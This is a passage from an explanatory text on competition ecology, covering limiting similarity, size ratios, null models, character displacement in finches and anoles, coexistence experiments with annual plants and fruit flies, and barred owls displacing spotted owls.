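The mix of five warblers may also have been temporary. All About Birds' *Spruce-Woods Warblers Revisited* reports that the mix of species in MacArthur's woods had changed 60 years later. The five species respond differently to outbreaks of spruce budworm, a caterpillar that becomes very abundant for a few years and then scarce, so the mix could change somewhat even without competition.

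### How similar is too similar?

In 1967 MacArthur and the ecologist Richard Levins tried to calculate how different competitors must be. Like the model that Song and colleagues used, theirs placed foods along a line and gave each species a bell-shaped curve of consumption. Let w be the width of each curve (its standard deviation) and d the distance between the centres of neighbouring curves. The competition coefficient α is the overlap between two species' curves divided by the overlap of one curve with itself:

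α = ∫U1·U2 dx / ∫U1² dx = exp(−d²/4w²)

U1 and U2 are the two curves, and x is position along the line. The formula follows because multiplying two bell curves of equal width gives a third, centred midway between them, whose height is proportional to exp(−d²/4w²). So α is 1 when the centres coincide, about 0.78 when they are one width apart and about 0.37 at two widths.

Now put three species at equal distances along the line, each able to reach a population of 1 when alone (its carrying capacity). The outer two are 2d apart. Doubling the distance multiplies d² by four, so their effect on each other is α⁴. Without the middle species, each outer species settles where N + α⁴·N = 1, which gives

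N = 1/(1 + α⁴)

A few individuals of the middle species then arrive and face competition from both sides. They increase only if

2α/(1 + α⁴) < 1

Rearranging gives 1 − 2α + α⁴ > 0, and the left side factors into (1 − α)(1 − α − α² − α³). Because α is less than 1, the condition becomes

α + α² + α³ < 1

which holds when α is below about 0.54, or when d is more than about 1.56 times w. If the species are any closer together, the outer two squeeze out the one between them. MacArthur and Levins called this limiting similarity.

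If only two species are present, the limit disappears. With equal carrying capacities, a newcomer grows when rare as long as α is less than 1, and that is true of any separation at all. Niche overlap ρ in this case is simply α, and the fitness ratio is the ratio of the two carrying capacities, so the condition from Chesson's theory applies directly. What shrinks as species become more similar is the range of carrying capacities at which they coexist:

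| Separation d/w | α | Two species: ratio of carrying capacities that allows coexistence | Three species: carrying capacity the middle one needs, if the others have 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 0.72 to 2.72 |
| 1.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 to 1.84 | 1.00 to 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 to 1.28 | 1.14 to 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1.056 to 1.064 |

The last column shows why theorists stopped looking for a single limit. At a separation of one width, a middle species with the same carrying capacity as its neighbours dies out, but one with a carrying capacity 20 per cent higher persists. At half a width, it persists alongside its neighbours only if its carrying capacity is between 5.6 and 6.4 per cent higher than theirs. It dies out if the advantage is smaller and drives out the other two if it is larger. The figure of 1.56 therefore depends on the assumption that all the species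 have the same carrying capacity.

The ecologist Peter Abrams reviewed the theory in 1983 and rejected a universal limit, because the limit depended on the shape of the use curves, how the resources renewed themselves and other details of the model. In 2009 he and Claus Rueffler showed that, for two species sharing a range of resources, some range of death rates always allows coexistence, however similar the species are. MacArthur had already moved in this direction in 1969, when he concluded in *Species Packing, and What Competition Minimizes* that inequality among the competition coefficients limits the number of coexisting species more than the size of the coefficients does.

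Simulations suggest that the older idea still has some practical value. In *Limiting similarity revisited*, Szabó and Meszéna (2006) packed many species evenly along a line and let them compete. All of them survived if carrying capacity, which reflects the supply of resources, followed a bell curve along the line. With any distinctly different pattern, most species died out, and the survivors were spaced roughly as far apart as the distance over which competition was strong.

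The bell-shaped competition curve is also a special case. *How Gaussian competition leads to lumpy or uniform species distributions* (2008) shows that it lies exactly on the boundary between curves that produce evenly spread species and curves that produce dense groups separated by gaps. *Species competition* (2008) discusses the surprising 2006 simulations in which Marten Scheffer and Egbert van Nes found such groups. A species in a gap competes with the groups on both sides, so it may do worse than one in a group of near-identical rivals. Exclusion still occurs within a group, but so slowly that the species can appear to coexist, as with Hubbell's nearly equal trees.

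### Hutchinson's ratio

Measuring resource use in the wild is laborious, so ecologists looked for an easier substitute. In an address published in 1959, Hutchinson compared the feeding parts of similar species that live together. Those of the larger species were usually 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as those of the smaller, averaging about 1.3. If body proportions stay the same, a ratio of 1.3 makes the larger animal roughly twice as heavy. He tentatively suggested that two species might need this much difference to live at the same level of a food web. For years afterwards, other ecologists treated 1.3 as almost a constant.

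In 1977 Henry Horn and Robert May found similar ratios in sets of kitchen skillets, musical instruments and children's bicycles. John Eadie and two colleagues offered a general explanation in 1987. They argued that sizes in nature often follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. The spread of that distribution is usually modest, so neighbouring sizes in a short list tend to have ratios of about 1.3.

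Chance alone can produce a size ratio of about 1.3 between neighbouring species. If five species are drawn at random from a lognormal distribution in which two thirds of all species are between 0.64 and 1.57 times the median size, the largest and smallest will on average be 2.33 standard deviations apart on the logarithmic scale. Dividing that distance among the four gaps gives a typical ratio between neighbours of 1.3. A ratio of 1.3 in five real species is therefore no evidence that competition spaced them out. Ecologists would need to show that the gaps are more regular, or wider, than chance would make them.

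### Chance or competition

Ecologists argued bitterly over whether chance could explain the patterns. In 1975 Jared Diamond published a study of birds on the islands around New Guinea. Some pairs of similar species had what he called checkerboard distributions, in which each island held one species or the other but never both. He explained such patterns by "assembly rules", based largely on competition, that determined which combinations of species could live together.

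Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that he had not shown what the distributions would look like without competition. Their null model shuffled species among islands at random but kept some features of the real data, such as the number of islands each species occupies and the number of species on each island. If two species each live on 5 of 20 islands, and each settled its islands without regard to the other, the chance that they share no island is about 19 per cent. A list of 100 bird species contains 4,950 pairs, so a researcher who searches it for pairs that share no island will find plenty even without competition. In the same year Donald Strong, Lynn Szyska and Simberloff compared the sizes of birds on several groups of islands, including Darwin's finches on the Galápagos, with random draws from a larger pool of species. The island birds mostly differed in size no more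 than the randomly drawn birds did.

Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected that the null model was not free of competition. If competition had already reduced the number of islands a species occupied, a model that kept this number fixed would count that effect as chance. They also argued that most pairs in a long species list, such as a hawk and a hummingbird, could never compete, so testing all pairs together would hide the few that did. Both objections are sound, but they do not prove that competition caused the checkerboards. Connor and Simberloff were right that Diamond had to rule out chance before crediting competition.

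In 1984 Dolph Schluter and Peter Grant estimated the seeds available on a number of Galápagos islands and calculated how many ground finches of each beak size those seeds could feed. The calculated numbers peaked at several beak sizes, and Schluter and Grant rarely found two species on the same peak. This is stronger evidence than a size ratio because the predicted spacing comes from the food supply rather than an assumed constant.

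Ecologists still argue about what to expect without competition. In *Effects of phylogenetic distance, niche overlap and habitat alteration on spatial co-occurrence*, Tóth, Alroy and colleagues (2025) used field records of 190 bat species and 1,197 bird species across tropical Central and South America. Instead of testing each pair against a null model, they estimated how far the presence of one species raises or lowers the odds of finding another. The estimate is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no association and negative numbers mean that the two tend to avoid sharing sites. Records of rare species provide very little evidence of association. If two species each occupy 8 of 50 sites, the most likely number of shared sites is 0 when the association is strongly negative and 4 when it is strongly positive. If each occupies only 2 sites, the most likely number is 0 in both cases. Tóth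 and colleagues therefore pooled many pairs with similar features.

If competition generally kept similar species apart, close relatives and species with the same diet should share fewer sites. Tóth and colleagues found that close relatives shared more, probably because they need similar habitats. After allowing for relatedness, pairs in the same broad dietary group varied most in how many sites they shared, which suggests that some pairs divide food between them while others exclude one another. Both groups are very large, so the average can hide strong competition between particular pairs. Sharing a dietary group is also weak evidence of niche overlap, since two insect-eating birds may eat different insects.

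### The ghost of competition past

Joseph Connell, an American ecologist known for his experiments on barnacles, argued in 1980 that even a real difference in the resources two species use does not show why they differ. The species may once have competed and then evolved apart, in which case an experiment today will find almost no competition. Or they may have evolved their habits in different places, for unrelated reasons, and met only later. Present differences look the same either way, and Connell mocked the habit of attributing them to "the ghost of competition past".

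William Brown and Edward O. Wilson introduced the term character displacement in 1956 for evolved divergence between competitors. Their evidence was that two species differ more where they live together than where each lives alone. The medium and small ground finches have clearly different beak sizes on large Galápagos islands where both live, while on some small islands with only one of them, its beak is intermediate in size. But such a pattern can have other causes. In the 1970s, Peter Grant re-examined Brown and Wilson's most famous case, two rock nuthatches of south-west Asia, and found that much of the difference between them followed gradual changes across each bird's range.

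By the early 1990s ecologists had drawn up six tests for whether competition had caused species to diverge. The differences between the species must be greater than chance would produce, reflect differences in resource use, have a genetic basis and have evolved where the species meet. More similar species must also compete more strongly, and the available resources must be the same where the species live together and where they live apart. Few studies can meet all six tests using only maps and museum specimens, and the strongest evidence comes from observing what happens when a competitor arrives.

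### Finches on Daphne Major

Peter and Rosemary Grant began studying the finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, in 1973. The island's medium ground finches (*Geospiza fortis*) live on seeds, and those with larger beaks can crack the large, hard fruits of the plant *Tribulus*. In 1977 a drought killed about 85 per cent of the medium ground finches. Small seeds ran out first, so the larger-beaked birds survived better and the next generation had larger beaks.

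The large ground finch (*G. magnirostris*) began breeding on the island in 1982. It eats *Tribulus* more efficiently than the medium ground finch does, and by 2003 there were about 350 of them. For two decades the medium ground finch showed no clear response. Then very little rain fell in 2003 and 2004, the two species used up the large seeds, and most birds of both species died. This time the medium ground finches with large beaks fared worst, because they depended on the food that the large ground finches had eaten. In 2006 the Grants reported that average beak size in the next generation had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations, the strongest evolutionary response in their 33 years of records. A genetic study in 2016 traced part of the change to a single region of the genome.

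The earlier drought works as a rough control, because a similar shortage favoured large beaks when the competitor was absent and small ones when it was present. This was one event on one island, and the two droughts were not identical, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the reversal. The timing is also relevant to the disputes over warblers and null models. An ecologist visiting in the 1990s would have seen two overlapping finches and no sign of divergence, because the competition that mattered came in a couple of dry years.

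### Anoles in Florida

An experiment with lizards provided the replication that was not possible on Daphne Major. The green anole (*Anolis carolinensis*) is native to Florida, and the brown anole (*A. sagrei*) arrived there from the Caribbean. Both eat small invertebrates and each will eat the other's young, so they compete by interference as well as by using up food. Without brown anoles, green anoles use the vegetation from the ground to the canopy. Brown anoles keep mostly to the ground and lower trunks.

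In 1995 the ecologist Todd Campbell released brown anoles on three small islands in a Florida lagoon and left three similar islands without them. Within months the green anoles on the invaded islands were perching higher. In 2010 Yoel Stuart and colleagues compared 11 islands in the same lagoon, six with brown anoles and five without, and published the results in 2014. Green anoles that lived alongside brown anoles still perched higher than those on the other islands. For their size, they also had toe pads that were about 4.5 per cent larger, with about 6.5 per cent more of the sticky scales that help a lizard hold on to smooth, narrow twigs. The toe pads had changed in about 20 generations.

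The researchers raised young from both kinds of island under identical laboratory conditions to see whether the difference was genetic, and the difference remained. They found little support for other explanations, such as differences between the islands' vegetation or the arrival of lizards from elsewhere. The study comes closer than most to passing all six tests, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing food from the effect of losing young to the other species.

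The two lizards' overlap near the ground correctly suggested that one would lose that space, but it could not show whether the green anole would persist. The green anole persisted because its fundamental niche included the canopy, which the brown anole hardly used. On an island with only low scrub, the same overlap might have led to exclusion. Fifteen years is also a short time to judge coexistence, and the experiment did not measure whether green anoles would recover after becoming rare, which ecologists have found easier to test on annual plants.

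## Annual plants: predicting the winner from measured niche overlap

Annual plants germinate, set seed and die within a year, and they stay where they are sown. An ecologist can plant them at any density and count all the seeds they produce by the end of the season, which isn't possible with warblers or anoles. Since the late 2000s, ecologists have used these counts to calculate niche overlap and the fitness ratio for pairs of real species. From those two values they predict which pairs will coexist, without having to watch them compete to the end. This partly answers the charge that Hardin's principle is circular, because ecologists can now measure overlap without knowing the outcome.

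### From seed counts to a forecast

Godoy, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues (2020), in *An excess of niche differences maximizes ecosystem functioning*, applied the method to ten annual species near Seville. They sowed plots with one species each, at one of four densities from 2 to 16 grams of seed per square metre, and grew scattered individuals of all ten species in every plot. Other plots held only the scattered individuals, to show how many seeds a plant makes with little competition. They counted each individual's seeds and its neighbours within 7.5 centimetres. They also recorded the fraction of seeds that germinated, and buried batches of 100 seeds to find out how many survived in the soil.

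They then fitted a curve to the counts. For a species A competing with a species B, it is

F = λ / (1 + aAA·nA + aAB·nB)

F is the number of seeds a plant produces, λ is the number it would produce without neighbours, and nA and nB are the numbers of neighbours of species A and B. The competition coefficients aAA and aAB work as before, but they reduce seed production instead of growth rate.

Suppose two species gave these counts:

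| Seeds per plant | Without neighbours | Among 8 of its own species | Among 8 of the other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Species B | 50 | 10 | 12.5 |

Eight neighbours of its own species cut A's seed production to a fifth, so 1 + 8·aAA = 5 and aAA is 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for aAB, 0.5 for aBB and about 0.38 for aBA. Niche overlap, calculated from these four coefficients as before, is 0.53. Both species should therefore persist if A is less than 1.89 times as fit as B.

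The fitness ratio for annual plants has two parts. One compares the species' sensitivity to neighbours, and in this example it favours A by a factor of 1.41. The other compares seed production, for which the ecologists calculate

η = g·λ / (1 − (1 − g)·s)

where g is the fraction of seeds that germinate and s is the fraction of the remaining seeds that survive the year. So η is the number of seeds a species produces, without neighbours, for each seed it loses to germination or death. If g is 0.5 and s is 0.6 for both species, η is about 71 for A and 36 for B. The ratio of the two values of η − 1 is 2.03, and multiplying it by 1.41 gives a fitness ratio of 2.87. This is above the limit of 1.89, so A should exclude B.

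Calculating what happens to a few plants of B in a settled population of A gives the same answer. A stops increasing at about 141 neighbours of its own species, when crowding has reduced its seed production from 71 seeds to one for each seed lost. Among that many plants of A, B produces only 0.66 seeds for each one it loses, so it declines. This happens even though each species competes more strongly with its own members than with the other species, because the competition coefficients leave out the difference in seed production. With the same coefficients, B would persist if it made just over 75 seeds without neighbours instead of 50.

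### Removing niche differences

In 2009 Jonathan Levine and Janneke HilleRisLambers used this approach to find out how much niche differences contribute to the diversity of a real plant community. They studied small annual plants from serpentine soils. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*, these plants grow on rocky outcrops in northern Santa Barbara County, where diversity is very high. From field measurements, they calculated the growth rate each species would have with only fitness differences and no niche differences. These rates differed by several orders of magnitude, enough for rapid exclusion.

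They then compared communities that changed naturally with communities whose seed mix they adjusted to follow the calculation. After two generations, the Shannon index of diversity, which rises with both the number of species and the evenness of their numbers, was more than 50 per cent higher in the natural communities. In another experiment, they varied how common each species was and found that populations grew faster when rare, as stable coexistence requires. These results are strong evidence that niche differences were maintaining coexistence. The experiments did not identify which differences were responsible, and two generations are too few to show which species would eventually have disappeared.

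Oscar Godoy and Levine tested pairwise forecasts in 2014 with native Californian annuals and introduced species that grew earlier in the season, at the same time or later. Differences in timing reduced niche overlap, but they had a larger effect on competitive ability. In field experiments, introduced species that grew later than the natives outcompeted them, while those that grew earlier lost to them. Predictions of coexistence based only on differences in growing season would therefore often have been wrong.

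### Which traits separate species, and which make them win

If an easily measured trait could predict niche overlap, ecologists would not need to sow hundreds of subplots for every forecast. Kraft, Godoy and Levine (2015), in *Plant functional traits and the multidimensional nature of species coexistence*, looked for such a trait in 18 annual species at a reserve in Santa Barbara County. They sowed 154 plots, in which every species grew among every other, and had enough data to fit the model for 102 of the 153 possible pairs. They also measured 11 traits of leaves, roots, seeds and whole plants. The table gives the correlations for some of these traits. In the last column, a positive value means that the species with more of the trait tended to be fitter.

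| Trait | Correlation with niche differences | Correlation with fitness differences |
|---|---|---|
| Date of peak fruiting | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Leaf size | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Maximum height | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Rooting depth | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Root length per gram | 0.23 | −0.30 |
| Seed mass | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Most of the traits correlated with fitness, and large, deep-rooted plants that fruited late tended to win. They won mainly because they produced more seeds, not because they were less sensitive to neighbours. No single trait correlated statistically significantly with niche differences. A combination of five traits correlated somewhat better (0.41), so the plants may divide their surroundings in several ways at once, or different pairs may divide them in different ways.

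The fitted model predicted coexistence for only 12 of the 102 pairs, and these 12 were more alike in leaf size and fruiting date than the others. In this grassland, similarity in the traits that determine competitive ability helped species coexist because it kept their fitness similar. Hutchinson and the ecologists who measured beaks in search of a minimum difference had assumed that similarity makes coexistence harder.

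Few pairs were predicted to coexist, even though all the species are common on the reserve. Kraft and colleagues measured competition between close neighbours in one cleared area during one season, which was drier than average. Across the reserve, differences in soil, weather, grazing animals and disease could allow a species to persist even if it would lose in any single small plot. The forecasts may therefore apply only to areas of a few square metres.

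The results for traits were different in the Spanish experiment. Pérez-Ramos, Matías and colleagues (2019), in *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions*, measured 19 traits on the ten species near Seville, including details of photosynthesis that the Californian study had not covered. They repeated the experiment with seeds sown 64 days later, so the plants received almost 40 per cent less rain. With normal rainfall, pairs that differed more in how efficiently they used water, or in leaf dry matter content, had larger niche differences. Under drought, neither trait had this effect, and efficient water use instead made a species a stronger competitor.

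The ranking of competitors also changed. The field marigold *Calendula arvensis* competed well in the wetter plots but lost much of its advantage in the drier ones, where the grass *Bromus madritensis* rose in the ranking. White mustard, *Sinapis alba*, ranked first in both, probably because it changed the form of its leaves and roots to suit the conditions. A forecast based on one year's measurements may therefore fail if the next year is drier.

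Variation within a species can also change the predicted outcome. In *Effects of intraspecific variation in a native species' phenology*, Godoy, González-Muñoz and Hart calculated that differences in timing among individuals of a native plant could allow it to coexist with an introduced *Lactuca* when one would otherwise exclude the other, though they could not rule out other outcomes.

### Do close relatives exclude each other?

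Relatedness is even easier to obtain than traits, because published family trees cover most species. Darwin suggested that close relatives compete hardest because they resemble each other most. In 2011 Cyrille Violle and colleagues tested this on single-celled animals that eat bacteria, as Gause's did, and found that close relatives excluded one another more often and more quickly. In 2013 Anita Narwani and colleagues tested it on freshwater green algae and found that relatedness affected neither niche differences nor fitness differences, and did not predict which species coexisted. In records from 1,077 lakes in the continental United States, relatedness also had no effect on which green algae occurred together.

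Godoy et al. (2014) tested whether relatedness predicts coexistence among the 18 Californian annuals. Niche differences had no relation to how closely two species were related, but distant relatives tended to differ more in fitness. On average this should make it harder for distant relatives to coexist, the opposite of what Darwin suggested. But fitness differences also varied more among distant relatives, and relatedness did not predict coexistence. The three experiments can all be right, because relatedness is a substitute for both overlap and the fitness ratio, and how well it works depends on whether the traits behind each have changed slowly or quickly in the group studied.

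### Niche differences or fitness differences?

In 2018 Peter Adler and colleagues searched more than 5,000 publications for measurements of how land plants affect both their own species and others, and found 39 usable studies. Where both effects were harmful, competition within a species was on average four to five times as strong as competition between species. Most of the other pairs involved a plant that suffered from its own species and benefited from the other species, which also favours coexistence.

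*Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion from a different type of experiment, in which researchers plant a species either in clumps or at random among other species. Plants harmed most by their own species should do worse in clumps. Some did, but others did better, and on average clumped plants performed about 12 per cent better, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis gave more weight to more reliable measurements, which may explain part of the disagreement. Adler and colleagues also found a larger gap in studies that followed the whole life cycle than in those that measured a single stage.

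Ecologists also disagree about whether niche differences or fitness differences usually determine the outcome. In 2022 Lisa Buche and colleagues compiled measurements for hundreds of species pairs from several groups of organisms and concluded that niche differences usually do. Pairs predicted to coexist had large niche differences, but their fitness differences were not especially small. Narwani and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for algae. But Funk and Wolf (2016) suggested that fitness differences may matter more in a plant community they studied to help restore invaded land.

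In an experiment with microbes, fitness differences also explained coexistence better than niche overlap did. Barber, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, began with a yeast and a sourdough bacterium, *Lactobacillus plantarum*, that coexisted stably. They grew the two for 925 generations, together in some cultures and separately in others. Bacteria that had evolved with the yeast could still coexist with it, but those that had evolved alone could not. The fitness gap explained 48 per cent of the variation in how strongly the strains coexisted, and niche overlap explained 8.5 per cent.

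These results are less contradictory than they look, partly because how much a quantity explains depends on how much it varies among the cases compared. The strains in the microbe experiment all descended from the same two ancestors and evolved in the same liquid, so their overlap may have changed little, whereas Buche and colleagues compared species with very different ways of life. Barber and colleagues also measured the fitness gap differently, as the ratio of the densities the two species reached alone, which leaves out their sensitivity to each other. And the outcomes that Buche and colleagues explained were forecasts calculated from the same coefficients as the niche differences, so their result shows what the model implies but does not test it.

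In the Seville experiment, pairs whose niche differences most exceeded the minimum needed for coexistence produced the most plant material. This excess predicted production better than niche differences or fitness differences did alone.

Overlap in diet can be a poor substitute for ρ, as studies of insects show. In 2007 Ian Kaplan and Robert Denno pooled published experiments on plant-eating insects to test the standard expectations about competition. Competition was common but usually lopsided, and it was about as strong between insects that feed differently, such as leaf chewers and sap suckers, as between insects that feed alike. It also did not increase with the amount of leaf eaten. An insect can harm another without taking its food, for instance by causing the plant to produce defensive chemicals or by attracting shared enemies, and a ρ calculated from diet would miss these effects.

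### Fruit flies in a warming vial

Few researchers have followed competitors long enough to check a forecast of exclusion. Terry (2024) did so in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, using two fruit flies from the rainforests of northern Queensland. *Drosophila pallidifrons* lives in the highlands and prefers cooler conditions, while *D. pandora* lives in the lowlands and tolerates heat. Terry asked when warming would allow *D. pandora* to exclude the highland fly.

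Each population lived in a small vial of food and began with three female and two male *D. pallidifrons*. The flies had two days to lay eggs, after which Terry removed and froze them to count later. Ten days later, Terry moved the newly emerged flies to a new vial to start the next generation. The temperature began at 24 °C and rose by 0.4 °C each generation for ten generations. In half of the vials, it also jumped up or down by 1.5 °C at random in some generations. Half of the vials in each temperature group received *D. pandora*, about 15 flies in the second generation and six more in the fourth and eighth. Each of the four combinations of temperature and competition had 60 vials, and Terry counted more than 58,000 flies.

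Terry fitted a model of temperature-dependent growth and competition to the counts, and calculated ρ and the fitness ratio at each temperature. Based on these values, the highland fly should exclude the lowland one at 24 °C. As the vials warm, the two should coexist for a time, until the lowland fly excludes the highland one at about 26.7 °C. Terry also used the model to simulate the vials generation by generation, without calculating ρ or the fitness ratio. The table gives the average generation in which the highland fly disappeared.

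| Treatment | Observed | Forecast from coexistence theory | Forecast from direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady warming, with competitor | 6.07 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| Variable warming, with competitor | 5.77 | 6.57 | 5.69 |
| Steady warming, alone | 7.55 | – | 6.31 |
| Variable warming, alone | 5.62 | – | 5.73 |

Under steady warming, the theory's forecast was about two generations late, an error of 0.8 °C. Terry points out that this is close enough to be useful, but that a rise of 0.8 °C takes several decades in most warming scenarios. The forecast was also imprecise, with a central range of 6.25 to 9.4 generations. On average, the highland fly disappeared at the temperature where the model gave the most support to coexistence. Under variable warming, the error was less than one generation.

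The forecast was probably late because the theory assumes very large populations. The vials that still held highland flies had only about 20 females on average, so chance could wipe out a population that was capable of growing, and no flies could arrive from elsewhere to replace it. Direct simulation includes chance and predicted the timing more accurately. But under steady warming it predicted almost the same extinction date with and without the competitor, whereas the competitor actually brought extinction forward by about one and a half generations.

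Terry fitted and tested the model on the same flies, which could make the forecast look better than it was. When he refitted the model without the vials used for the main test, the threshold rose to 27.4 °C, which the vials would have reached between the ninth and tenth generations. That is more than three generations late, although the uncertainty range included the earlier forecast.

Warming reduced the niche overlap between the two flies, which by itself would have made coexistence easier. The highland fly still died out because heat shifted the fitness ratio against it faster than overlap fell. The lower overlap delayed exclusion in the model's forecast, so a forecast based on fitness alone would have predicted exclusion earlier than the model did.

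### The shortage of field tests

Terry regards the accuracy of the fly experiment as close to the best ecologists can expect, since it involved two species in controlled conditions and far more replicates than usual. Forecasts are harder to check in the field. In 2010 Adam Siepielski and Mark McPeek surveyed 323 studies that had drawn conclusions about coexistence in natural communities and found that only seven had tested in any way whether the species could increase when rare. Most of the others had shown that species living together differed in some respect. Siepielski and McPeek argued that many of these species might be occurring together without coexisting, for instance because one was slowly disappearing or because new individuals kept arriving from elsewhere.

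Since then, researchers have estimated growth when rare for dozens of communities, and the 39 studies that Adler and colleagues collected show that self-limitation is common among plants. This answers part of the criticism. But most of the new estimates come from fitting a model to one season's growth. They predict what should happen if conditions stay the same, and few researchers have returned to check.

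Researchers can also check predictions against where species already live. Lyu and Alexander (2022), in *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges*, grew seven lowland and seven highland plant species at 890, 1,400 and 1,900 metres in the Swiss Alps, and calculated whether each could persist with and without competitors. Most species could have lived at all three heights without competitors. When competitors were present, the highland species on average could persist at the top site but not at the bottom one, which agrees with their absence from the lowlands.

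The agreement was weaker for the lowland plants. Competition reduced their growth at the top site, but the model still predicted that most of them would persist there, well above their natural upper limit. The experiment may have left out something that keeps them lower down, or they may not yet have spread as far as they could. The shifts in niche overlap and fitness with elevation, which seemed to explain the pattern, were also no longer statistically significant once Lyu and Alexander allowed for the uncertainty in the model's estimates.

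Even this check requires plants that researchers can move and sow. A test like the one on fruit flies would take longer than a human lifetime for trees, large mammals and birds of prey, so most of the evidence for these species comes from replacements that began before anyone had measured either competitor.

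## Spotted owls and red squirrels: displacement of native species

Ecologists can rarely watch one owl species displace another from start to finish, but they can remove one species and measure what happens to the other. This is the most direct field test of competition because it changes the suspected cause, whereas maps, diets and beak sizes show only patterns that competition may have produced. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, removing all N2 individuals of species 2 raises the growth rate per head of species 1 by r1·a12·N2. If the population of species 1 then grows no faster than in similar places where species 2 remains, a12, the competitive effect of species 2 on species 1, must be close to zero, however much their diets overlap.

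A removal experiment measures the total harm that one species does to another, whether through competition for food, fighting or a shared disease, so it does not show which of these is responsible. It also does not show how strongly each species limits itself, which ecologists need to know to calculate niche overlap, and it cannot detect competition that ended long ago.

### Connell's barnacles

Joseph Connell published the model experiment on competitive exclusion in 1961. He worked on a rocky shore on the Isle of Cumbrae in Scotland, where two species of barnacle live. As Macmillan's *Competition can affect species' distributions* describes, larvae of both species settle between the tide marks, but adult stellate barnacles (*Chthamalus stellatus*) live mostly near the top and adult acorn barnacles (*Semibalanus balanoides*) lower down.

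Barnacles cement themselves to the rock and never move, so Connell could map each one and come back to see whether it had survived. He moved stones carrying young stellate barnacles to lower levels, let acorn barnacles settle on them, and then cleared the acorn barnacles from half of each stone. On the cleared halves, the stellate barnacles survived well, even far below their usual band. On the other halves, the faster-growing acorn barnacles smothered them, crushed them or pried them off the rock.

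The stellate barnacle's fundamental niche therefore covers most of the shore, but interference from acorn barnacles confines it to a strip at the top, where heat and drying kill acorn barnacles. In a later experiment high on the shore, acorn barnacles survived the summer under an opaque roof and overgrew the stellate barnacles, but died under a transparent one. The weaker competitor persists because it tolerates conditions that its rival does not, as *Gammarus deubeni* does in brackish water.

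In 1983 two reviews counted how often such experiments had found competition. Connell's covered 527 experiments on 215 species, drawn from 72 studies. He found competition in most of the studies, slightly more than half of the species and about two fifths of the experiments. Thomas Schoener's covered more than 150 studies and found competition, at least some of the time, in 90 per cent of the studies and 76 per cent of the species. Part of the gap comes from the unit of counting. A study that detects competition in one of its ten experiments counts as one success in a tally of studies, but as one success and nine failures in a tally of experiments.

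Both tallies probably overstate how common competition is in nature, since ecologists usually experiment on species they already suspect of competing, and journals may be less willing to publish negative results. Most of the experiments were also small and short. Testing for competition in a bird of prey that lives for more than a decade and defends many square kilometres of forest takes a much larger and longer experiment.

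### Barred owls and spotted owls

The northern spotted owl (*Strix occidentalis caurina*) lives in conifer forests from British Columbia to northern California and hunts mainly flying squirrels and woodrats. The United States listed it as threatened in 1990, chiefly because logging had destroyed much of the old forest it needs. The government later restricted logging on federal land, but the owl kept declining. By then the barred owl (*S. varia*), a slightly larger relative from eastern North America, was spreading through the same forests. It had crossed the continent during the twentieth century, probably helped by the trees settlers planted and the fires they suppressed on the Great Plains, and it now lives throughout the northern spotted owl's range.

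David Wiens and two colleagues followed 29 spotted owls and 28 barred owls with radio transmitters in western Oregon between 2007 and 2009. Their results, published in 2014, show how large the barred owl's advantages are:

| | Spotted owl | Barred owl |
|---|---|---|
| Territories held by pairs in the 745 km² study area | 15 | 82 |
| Average home range (hectares) | 1,843 | 581 |
| Annual survival | 81% | 92% |
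| Share of diet, by weight, from flying squirrels, woodrats, rabbits and hares | 81% | 49% |

Barred owl pairs produced 4.4 times as many young as spotted owl pairs. Neighbouring owls of the two species overlapped by an average of 81 per cent in the types of forest they used, but only 42 per cent in diet. Barred owls eat most of what spotted owls eat, as well as many animals that live in streams or on the ground or are active by day. They can therefore live on less land, reach much higher densities and continue to thrive when flying squirrels become scarce.

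Barred owls also aggressively defend territories against both spotted owls and other barred owls, so diet alone may overstate the spotted owl's room to coexist. Spotted owls avoided places near the centres of barred owl territories, and every spotted owl pair that tried to nest within 1.5 kilometres of a barred owl nest failed to raise young. Wiens and his colleagues concluded that barred owls keep spotted owls from the space, and therefore the food, they need to breed. In a review, Patterson and Drury found that such interference can prevent coexistence or cause local extinction even when two species do not compete for resources.

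These comparisons left open whether spotted owls were declining for other reasons, such as the loss of old forest, with barred owls moving into the gaps. In 2021, Wiens and a larger group reported a removal experiment that tested this in five areas of Washington, Oregon and California. In each area, trained shooters killed barred owls in one part and left them alone in the other. The researchers used marked birds to estimate the survival, movement and recruitment of spotted owls in both parts over many years before and after the removals began. This design separates the effect of removal from the effects of bad years that harm owls everywhere and of lasting differences between the two parts.

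After the removals, spotted owl numbers fell by an average of 0.2 per cent a year where shooters had removed barred owls, and by 12.1 per cent a year where they had not. At those rates, a treated population would keep about 98 per cent of its owls after ten years and an untreated one about 28 per cent. Removal mainly improved the survival of spotted owls and had a weaker effect on the number of new owls joining the population, which helps to explain why numbers stabilised but did not grow. The experiment provides strong evidence that barred owls were causing most of the current decline. It does not rule out logging as a contributing cause, since spotted owls survive better where there is more old forest, and a population already reduced by habitat loss can withstand fewer further losses.

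### The dispute over shooting barred owls

In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. This is about 15,000 a year, which the agency estimates is less than half of one per cent of the North American population. The plan also aims to protect the California spotted owl, a related subspecies whose range barred owls have begun to enter.

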